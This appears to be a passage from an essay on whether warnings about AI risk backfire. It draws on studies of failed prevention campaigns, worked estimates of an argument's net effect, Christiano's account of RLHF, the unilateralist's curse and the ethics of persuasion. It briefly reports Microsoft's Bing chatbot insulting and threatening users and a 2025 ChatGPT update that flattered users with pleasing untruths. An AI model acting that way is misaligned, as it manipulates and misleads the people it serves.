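Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by releasing particles high in the atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. Some scientists have hesitated even to discuss it, because people who hear of a quick remedy may stop trying to cut emissions. Researchers call this problem moral hazard.

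*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested whether learning about solar geoengineering makes people less willing to act on climate change. The experiment told some of its 2,284 participants, who were chosen to represent the American population, about solar geoengineering. All participants could then give money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities, or click on links to climate petitions. They also said whether they supported a carbon tax and meant to reduce their own emissions. The information made no significant difference to what participants did or said.

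A result like this can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo therefore used an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides how large an effect would have to be to matter and then checks whether the data rule out an effect that large. Their data did, which makes their experiment much more informative than the chlamydia study, which also found no significant difference but could rule out almost nothing. Similarly, in a test on about 340,000 people on Facebook, messages about geoengineering generally did not change people's willingness to support an environmental charity, except when the messages used extreme arguments or came from extreme speakers.

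Both experiments measured what members of the public did soon after reading a short text. But most people who worry about moral hazard worry about governments and oil companies, which could keep using geoengineering as an excuse for years.

### What separates the harmful campaigns from the harmless ones

Fear alone does not explain why some campaigns backfire. The prisoners in New Jersey set out to terrify their visitors, but the reformatory tour in Michigan did harm without the terrifying talk, and the dramatic advertisements about marijuana seem to have worked on thrill-seekers. A vulnerable audience is not enough to make a campaign backfire either, because the many depressed students in Gould's trial came to no harm.

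A better explanation is that a message does harm when it gives people a new reason to do what it warns against. A wildlife trader who learns of a coming ban has a financial reason to buy now. If the evaluators of the drug campaign were right, its advertisements gave some teenagers the impression that everyone else was using marijuana. By contrast, teenagers already know that suicide exists, and asking them about it doesn't make death more attractive. The HPV vaccine removes a danger of sex that few teenagers were thinking about. Someone who reads about geoengineering gains nothing by then refusing to donate to a climate charity.

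This explanation fits the wildlife trade best and the prison visits worst. The prisoners may have impressed some of the teenagers, or teenagers who travelled to the prison together may have become friends and been a worse influence on each other than their friends at home, but no trial has tested either idea. It is also easy to find a pattern in six cases after seeing how they turned out. The drug and wildlife studies, which found harm, also did not assign anyone at random, while the studies of suicide questions and geoengineering did. If researchers could run a randomized trial of the drug advertisements, they might find no harm.

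If the explanation is right, a warning that AGI is near and that rivals are building it combines two possible causes of backfire. One is a deadline, which seems to have caused the harm in the wildlife trade. The other is news of what other people are doing, which may have caused the harm in the drug campaign.

### Why famous backfires cannot give a rate

Prison visits appear in many books and lectures about good intentions gone wrong. People choose such stories because the campaigns backfired, so the stories are not evidence of how often campaigns backfire. A reader who has met a dozen of them may still feel that it happens all the time.

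Suppose that 30 of 1,000 campaigns backfire. Authors write about 20 of those 30, because they make good stories, and about 10 of the other 970. Two-thirds of the campaigns that readers hear about have then backfired, although the true rate is 3 per cent. If 300 of the 1,000 backfire instead, and authors again write about 20 of them and 10 of the rest, readers hear about the same proportion of backfires, but the true rate is 30 per cent. Readers therefore can't infer the true rate from the stories. The founding of DeepMind and the memo from Kabul also attract attention because they make good stories, while nobody writes about the warnings that al-Qaeda ignored.

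If 1,000 campaigns had no effect and researchers tested each at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 25 would look significantly harmful by chance alone. Those 25 might become better known than the 950 that showed no significant effect. But some real backfires go undetected, because most organisations don't measure their results against a comparison group, and some stop looking when the results are bad, as the Californian officials did.

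To estimate how often campaigns backfire, researchers would have to choose the campaigns before knowing their results, for example by taking every campaign one government agency funded over ten years, and then measure them all. Nobody seems to have done this for warnings. The nearest evidence is on programmes for young offenders in general. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 earlier reviews and found that these programmes reduce reoffending on average. The correlation was −0.09, which means that if half the young people in a study attend a programme and half of the whole group reoffend, about 45.5% of those who attend will reoffend, compared with 54.5% of those who do not. Prison visits are therefore an exception among these programmes. However, many of the programmes offer help rather than warnings, and the average does not show what share of them do harm.

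Successful warnings get less attention than they deserve. Florida ran an anti-smoking campaign called "truth" from 1998 to 2001, and *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* reports that smoking among young people fell by 31.3 per cent in that time. The study had no comparison group, and smoking kept falling after the campaign ended, though more slowly, so something else was probably helping. But the evidence is no worse than the documentary's evidence for prison visits, and the campaign, unlike the visits, may have worked.

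### From teenagers to presidents

These studies give people who plan warnings for ministers or company founders reason to distrust their own impressions. The prisoners and parents who supported *Scared Straight* were wrong, and so were the people who feared that a questionnaire would make students suicidal. If intuition fails this often about teenagers, it is unlikely to do better with heads of government, who are less familiar to most people. The California trial also showed that changes in attitude are a poor substitute for changes in behaviour, so an official who says he is deeply concerned after a briefing on AI may still not act.

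The numbers from these trials apply much less well to messages about AGI. A trial measures the average effect on many people, while a message about AGI could do most of its harm through one person. Suppose that 1,000 people hear a lecture on the dangers of AI and none of them goes on to found an AI company. By a statistical rule of thumb, when an event happens to none of *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. So if 100,000 people read the lecture online, up to about 300 of them might found companies, even though nobody in the trial did. The experiments that showed headlines about AI to ordinary adults have the same limit.

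Rival governments respond to each other's AI programmes, so a small effect on one could become a large effect on both. This differs from most trials, in which researchers assume that what happens to one participant does not affect the rest. For example, a student who answers questions about suicide doesn't change the survey answers of a student in another classroom. One mechanism suggested for the marijuana advertisements is that they made teenagers think everyone else smoked marijuana. A similar mechanism might be much stronger between governments, because a general who thinks that every other army is building a weapon will feel unsafe without one, whereas a teenager can refuse marijuana with little to fear.

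The wildlife trade is probably the closest of these cases to an AI race. The traders are experienced and have money at stake. They know when the ban will start, and each can guess that the others are buying too. But a trader only has to follow the price, while a president also has to consider voters, allies and his own generals, any of whom might restrain him or urge him on.

Researchers could get closer to the right audience by running experiments on officials. Political scientists have occasionally sent information to a random subset of legislators and compared their votes with those of the rest. The same method could show whether a briefing on AI makes legislators more interested in safety rules or in beating China. It would work for a few hundred legislators facing the same vote, but not for a president making a single decision. Investigators would have to trace that decision through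 letters and minutes, as historians did with Roosevelt's.

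## Estimating the net effect of an argument

Anyone deciding whether to publish a warning about AI has to estimate its effect without testing it on the few people whose reactions matter most. The estimate will be rough, but writing it down shows which guesses it depends on.

### From listeners to risk

The estimator first predicts who will hear the argument and what they will come to believe, then guesses what they will do differently and how much that will change the risk. Finally, the estimator subtracts any change that would have happened without the argument.

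The early steps are easier to check than the later ones. An author can count copies sold, and an experiment can show what people believe after reading a few pages. Finding out what readers do is harder, because an important reader may act years later and never mention the book. Nobody can measure how much one more AI company or safety researcher changes the chance of a catastrophe, so that figure has to come from a theory about how AI will develop. People often forget to subtract what would have happened without the warning, because they have records only of who read it and what those readers did next.

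Suppose an institute sends an essay on AI to 1,000 people, and 600 forget it. Another 300 accept only the first half of Karnofsky's two-part message, that the technology will be powerful. The remaining 100 also accept the case for caution, and each does something that lowers the risk by one unit (say, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe), for a total of 100 units. If each of the 300 raises the risk by a third of a unit, the effects cancel. If each raises it by more, the essay seems to have backfired.

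But 80 per cent of the 300 would have acted the same way without the essay, perhaps because friends in the industry had already told them that AI would make them rich. Half of the 100 would have become cautious anyway. So the essay led 60 people to raise the risk and 50 to lower it. The effects now cancel if each of the 60 raises the risk by five sixths of a unit.

The subtraction can reverse the answer, even though the listeners' actions are the same in both calculations. If each of the 300 people in the harmful group raises the risk by half a unit, the harm before the subtraction is 150 units and the benefit is 100, so the essay appears to have added 50 units of risk. After the subtraction, the harm is 30 units and the benefit is 50, so the essay lowered the risk by 20 units.

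### Which guesses decide the sign

The table shows how much harm each person in the first group can do before the essay backfires, if each person in the second group still does one unit of good. Each row changes one thing about the example.

| Change to the example | People the essay made more dangerous | People the essay made more careful | Harm per person at which the effects cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
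| None | 60 | 50 | 0.83 |
| Audience twice as large | 120 | 100 | 0.83 |
| Clearer essay: 200 accept only the power, 200 also accept caution | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Only half of the 300 would have acted the same anyway | 150 | 50 | 0.33 |
| 90 per cent of the 100 would have acted the same anyway | 60 | 10 | 0.17 |

If new listeners are like the existing ones, a larger audience makes an argument's net effect bigger but doesn't change whether it raises or lowers the risk. That depends on what share of listeners take in the whole message, what each group would have done anyway, and how much harm one person does compared with the good another does.

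What people would have done without an argument changes over time. When Yudkowsky began writing about AGI, a future founder might not have come across the idea anywhere else. By 2026 hardly anyone needs an essay to learn that AI is powerful, so an essay saying so will turn few additional people into competitors. It may also do less good than it once would have, because many people who would listen to a case for caution have already heard one.

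The example also assumes that everyone who accepts the whole message reduces the risk. Shane Legg understood the danger and still co-founded DeepMind, the first well-known AGI company. If 10 of the 50 careful people found or join AI companies, and each of those 10 raises the risk by three units, the benefit falls from 50 units to 40 and the harm rises from 30 to 60. The essay then raises the risk by 20 units overall, even though most of the people it influenced became more careful.

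### When an argument brings a technology forward

A warning may make a dangerous technology arrive sooner and also help people prepare for it. Estimating the net effect then requires comparing the loss of time to prepare with the benefit of using the remaining time better.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AGI would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrived today, and that each year of preparation lowers this by half a percentage point. Without the warning, AGI arrives in 12 years, when the risk has fallen to 14 per cent. The warning attracts investors, who bring the date forward by two years. It also attracts researchers, who increase the reduction from each year of preparation to 0.7 points. Ten such years lower the risk to 13 per cent, so the warning helped even though it sped up AGI. If it had brought the date forward by four years, the risk would have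 been 14.4 per cent. The two effects cancel if the warning brings the date forward by about three years and five months.

However, the value of a year depends on when it falls. Much safety research needs capable AI systems to study, so losing a year before such systems exist may matter little, but losing one just before the dangerous ones arrive could do great harm. A delay can also shrink by itself. If companies spend less on AI now because they underestimate it, they may spend faster later to catch up, leaving researchers less time at the stage when it is most useful.

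### Paul Christiano's estimate

Few people have published a numerical estimate of the harm their own safety work may have done. Christiano (2023) did so in a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, which defended his research two months after ChatGPT came out. He had helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second program learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that this program rates highly. Critics thought that this research, which was intended to make AI safer, had mainly made it more profitable. Christiano was assessing research rather than an argument, but the steps for estimating the net effect are the same.

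He had seen RLHF as a first stage toward supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily judge, for instance by having other AI systems help judge it. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it later. A working version would let researchers see which of the predicted failures occurred.

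In the footnote, he made what he called a wild guess about how much his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI between 2017 and 2020. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated it most, but not among the top 10. He thought he had increased the rate of progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

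The number is small largely because he subtracted what he thought would have happened anyway. He expected other people would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and he thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

Christiano added the footnote partly in response to Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had disagreed with him in the comments. Habryka attributed about $10 billion of new investment in AI to ChatGPT, and most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that anyone who credited ChatGPT with so much would also have to credit GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and the surprising success of the transformer, and the credit would then add up to far more than the whole change. This check is useful but imperfect, because credit can correctly add up to more than the whole. If a safe needs two keys, each key is responsible for the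 whole result in the sense that the safe would have stayed shut without it.

They then found that they had been thinking of different totals. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this. He guessed that such an increase would bring AGI forward by a week or two, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks in all. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money would go more directly into AGI than most, and because ChatGPT might have made competition between Google and Microsoft much worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

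Their estimates for ChatGPT still differed by a factor of about five, but they had found out why. Even Habryka's estimate of eight lost weeks may imply only a small increase in risk. If a year of preparation lowers the risk by half a percentage point, as in the invented example, losing eight weeks raises it by about 0.08 points, and RLHF would have to lower the risk by only that much to compensate. This calculation leaves out the harm of bringing more companies into the race, which worried Habryka more than the lost time.

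Christiano also admitted a mistake about the benefits. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on fairly small language models, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked on other problems in the meantime.

Later events have supported each side on some points. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, and it insulted and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that companies needed RLHF to make a product they could sell. Others thought Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly. RLHF and simpler methods that use the same kind of human comparisons then became standard in the industry. This fits Christiano's view that companies would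 eventually have adopted something like RLHF anyway, but it cannot show how long that would have taken.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said that relying on their ratings was part of the cause. Researchers had long predicted that a model trained to please people would sometimes tell them pleasing things that weren't true. This is the kind of evidence Christiano hoped RLHF would provide, although it came from a product that millions of people were using.

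His claim that RLHF does not seem to increase the abilities most relevant to risk has held up less well. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length and act as agents. Much of this training uses programs rather than human judgements to check the results, so it is not RLHF. But earlier work on RLHF gave engineers experience with reinforcement learning on language models, which may have led to agents being developed sooner.

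The benefits include careers as well as methods. In 2024 the American government made Christiano head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, and his work on RLHF probably helped to qualify him. According to *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, people now also raise the same worry about tests for dangerous abilities and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

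### One disaster among a hundred campaigns

Christiano has also argued that well-intentioned people worry too much about doing enormous harm by accident. He thinks changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, so a serious project is more likely to achieve nothing than to cause a disaster.

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, often say that the best charities do many times more good than average ones. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argued that the reasons for believing this also suggest that the worst charities do many times more harm than ordinary failures, and so give us reason to worry more about doing harm.

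The effect of a project is often the product of several factors. If one speech reaches ten times as many people as another, its listeners are ten times as influential, and each changes the risk by ten times as much, then its effect is a thousand times as large, whether good or bad. A project can also crowd out a better one. If an incompetent group takes up an important cause first, a more competent group may leave it alone, and the good it would have done is lost.

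If 99 campaigns each lower a risk by one unit and one raises it by 200, together they raise it by 101 units. Kokotajlo and Oprea therefore object to judging a type of project by its best example, and suggest that stopping a very harmful project can be one of the best things an altruist does.

Counting past successes can easily miss such disasters. If one campaign in a hundred is disastrous, someone who examines 100 campaigns at random will find no disasters 37 per cent of the time. That person will then conclude that campaigns lower the risk by one unit on average, when they raise it by about one.

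Christiano's point about effort is sensible, but it applies less well to warnings than to research, because a listener with money may supply the effort needed to turn a warning into great harm. In the example with 60 dangerous and 50 careful listeners, suppose that most of the 60 do only a tenth of a unit of harm each, but that one of them might found a company and do 100 units. The warning still lowers the risk on average unless the chance that such a person is present exceeds about 44 per cent. That chance is probably tiny at a lecture to students, but it may be substantial at a dinner for billionaires.

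Arguments for reducing a risk can, in rare cases, lead to disaster, but staying silent is not safe either, because withholding a good warning can do just as much harm.

### When the evidence does not settle the sign

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argued that people sometimes have no reasonable way to decide whether an action will do more good than harm. She began with a kind of case that she called simple cluelessness, which she thought was not a real problem. Helping an old lady across the road might delay several strangers by a few seconds, and one of them might then conceive a different child that night, who grows up to be a dictator. But refusing to help could produce a dictator in the same way. As far as anyone knows, the two possibilities are equally likely, so they cancel in the calculation of expected value.

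Complex cluelessness is harder to handle, because there are real reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to protect children from malaria. The nets save lives, but saving lives also affects the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population. Unlike the stories about dictators, these arguments don't mirror each other, so calling the odds even would be arbitrary.

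Warnings about AI seem similar to the bednet case, because there are reasons to think they make officials more careful and other reasons to think they make officials race. The race model can predict whether a warning raises or lowers risk only after someone specifies what each team believed before the warning and how hostile it is to its rivals.

Greaves explored the idea that a person in this position should have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the essay example, someone might know only that each dangerous listener does between 0.1 and 2 units of harm. The effects cancel at 0.83, so the essay helps below that figure and backfires above it. On a permissive rule, the institute may either publish or stay silent, because neither choice is better across the whole range. On a stricter rule, an option is acceptable only if no alternative is better at any point in the range,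 so neither choice would be acceptable.

Other philosophers disagree about how far the problem extends. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* that if the permissive rule is right, many of the priorities effective altruists have proposed are hard to defend, because the indirect effects of any choice are so important and so obscure. Yim denied in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that simple and complex cases really differ, and concluded that cluelessness is worse than Greaves believes.

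Simon Friederich sorted the cases by whether their causes were sensitive or insensitive. A cause is sensitive if a small change in circumstances would have prevented its effect. Thiel's investment in DeepMind depended on who met whom at a conference in 2010, so Yudkowsky could hardly have foreseen it. Wildlife traders would hurry to beat almost any ban they heard about months in advance, so a government can plan for that. An estimate is more reliable when it depends mainly on the effects of insensitive causes.

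Greaves also considered the sceptical reply that people must eventually settle on some probabilities and can simply act on them. Many people who work on AI safety do roughly this. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky as saying that the odds of his work doing good are "worse than 51/49", though he still thinks it is a great cause. The list gives about a 60 per cent chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, but says this estimate could easily change.

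A speaker can sometimes avoid the need for a more precise estimate by changing the message. With the clearer essay in the table, the effects cancel only if each dangerous listener does 2.5 units of harm. The institute was sure that the harm was at most two units, so this essay lowers the risk throughout the range.

### Ten groups with the same information

A mistaken estimate is also more likely to lead to publication when several groups can each act on their own judgement. Suppose that ten groups have each discovered something that would do more harm than good if it became public, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging this and publishing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent.

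Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a harmful argument can be published even when everyone wants only the common good. If *N* groups each independently have a probability *p* of wrongly judging that publishing would do good, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The curse resembles a problem in auctions, where, as Armstrong (2016) puts it in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, the winner has paid too much in the estimation of all the other bidders.

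In practice, groups that work on the same risk read the same essays and know the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If they always agreed, the chance of publication would be only 10 per cent. For groups that partly think alike, it is between 10 and 65 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse also affects the subtraction of what would have happened anyway. If there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine groups would publish, one group's silence keeps the information secret only 39 per cent of the time. Each of the ten groups can therefore truthfully say that the information would probably have come out anyway, but if all ten publish for that reason, it certainly comes out.

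Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies. The groups can share their reasons, unless sharing them would release the information. A group that cannot talk to the others can assume that its estimate is the most optimistic and demand a larger expected benefit before it acts. In one version of their model, the minimum estimate that justifies acting is about twice as high for four groups as for two. The groups could also agree to follow a majority vote, or each could publish only if it thinks most of the others would approve.

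The same reasoning can produce too much silence. If any one member of a community can stop a useful warning, the most pessimistic member will decide for everyone. A norm against speaking about AI until all experts agree would have this effect.

One example Bostrom and colleagues use is Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might allow a chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. They say he set off Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues after the war began. This probably gives him too much credit, because Frisch and Peierls did their calculations separately. But their separate work makes the example better, because it means Rotblat could not have kept the idea secret by himself.

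Bostrom and colleagues admit that history provides an objection to their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most people with access to them presumably thought that a leak would do harm. If he had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful acts of this kind may be more memorable than failed ones. They also point out that the vote could include the people who would have to live with the result, and many Americans would have voted for the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up their admission and defends people who act without permission.

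### Should speakers manage what people believe?

Someone who has made these estimates may be tempted to choose whatever message will produce the reaction they want. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this "second-guessing". The speaker treats other people as irrational and plays on their biases, hoping they will respond more sensibly than they would to an honest case.

Bostrom illustrated this with an argument for building a technology at once because it is dangerous. People need a long time to prepare for the technology, but they will take it seriously only when a large project to build it is under way. An early project would take longer to succeed because fewer of the necessary tools exist, so starting now gives people the most time to prepare. Bostrom did not endorse the argument, but it resembles some defences of AI companies. It also has something in common with Christiano's remark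 that an earlier public awakening to AI might have been a good thing.

Bostrom acknowledged that nobody can predict how a message will fare over years of public debate. He thought a speaker might still plan for its near-term effects and treat everything later as a random walk. This would work if there were no reason to expect the later effects to go one way rather than the other, but not if there were conflicting reasons that were hard to weigh. He also objected to such strategizing on moral grounds. When everyone tries to outwit everyone else, people waste effort and find it harder to learn what others really think, and sincere people have trouble being believed.

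The estimate can include loss of trust like any other harm. The essay in the first example lowered the risk by 20 units when each dangerous listener did half a unit of harm. Suppose the institute slants that essay and expects to publish ten more of the same value, which would lose half their effect if readers found out. Discovery would reduce their combined benefit by 100 units, so even a 10 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 10 units, half of what the first essay gained. A dishonest speaker also harms other people who give warnings, and is likely to leave that harm out of the estimate.

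Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks that people who fear AI have been much too cautious about what they say. In June 2025, a few months before he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he urged them to state their real concern plainly. He thought they could be blunt in content and still polite in tone. He described a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps in as little as three years.

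Soares thought that voicing a milder worry than the real one also makes listeners suspicious. One of his examples was California's SB 1047, whose drafters he had advised to say more about extinction and include stronger rules. He believed politicians saw the bill as an attempt by big companies to keep out small ones, because people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual safety reports. A friend who had helped draft the bill thought instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both views. He recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that his memory might be biased in his favor.

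Soares's main evidence was the reception of the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly and one gave a more qualified statement, which was much more than they had expected. However, most of the politicians and AI researchers they asked declined to comment. The responses were evidence about who would listen and what they might believe, but not about what those people would do or whether their actions would lower the risk.

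One reader objected that "this should stop" can be true and still be dangerous advice. He compared it to the slogans of Iranian leftists who wanted to end the Shah's rule and did not get the government they hoped for. Another reader thought that strengthening SB 1047 would only have made it easier to attack, since the companies that lobbied against the bill would not have supported a stricter one.

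A speaker can follow Karnofsky's advice to choose audiences carefully and still be candid. He can talk to a safety regulator before a general, explain the shared danger before the power of the technology, and leave out instructions for making a virus, all without saying anything he does not believe. He can also test two honest explanations to see which one people understand.

The conflict arises when the message that tests best is not the speaker's reason for speaking. In the 2025 test of messages about AI, warnings about jobs and children had more potential to mobilise people than warnings about extinction. A group that fears extinction might win more support by talking about jobs instead. But a legislator persuaded this way will reasonably write a law about jobs, which could leave the risk of extinction unchanged.
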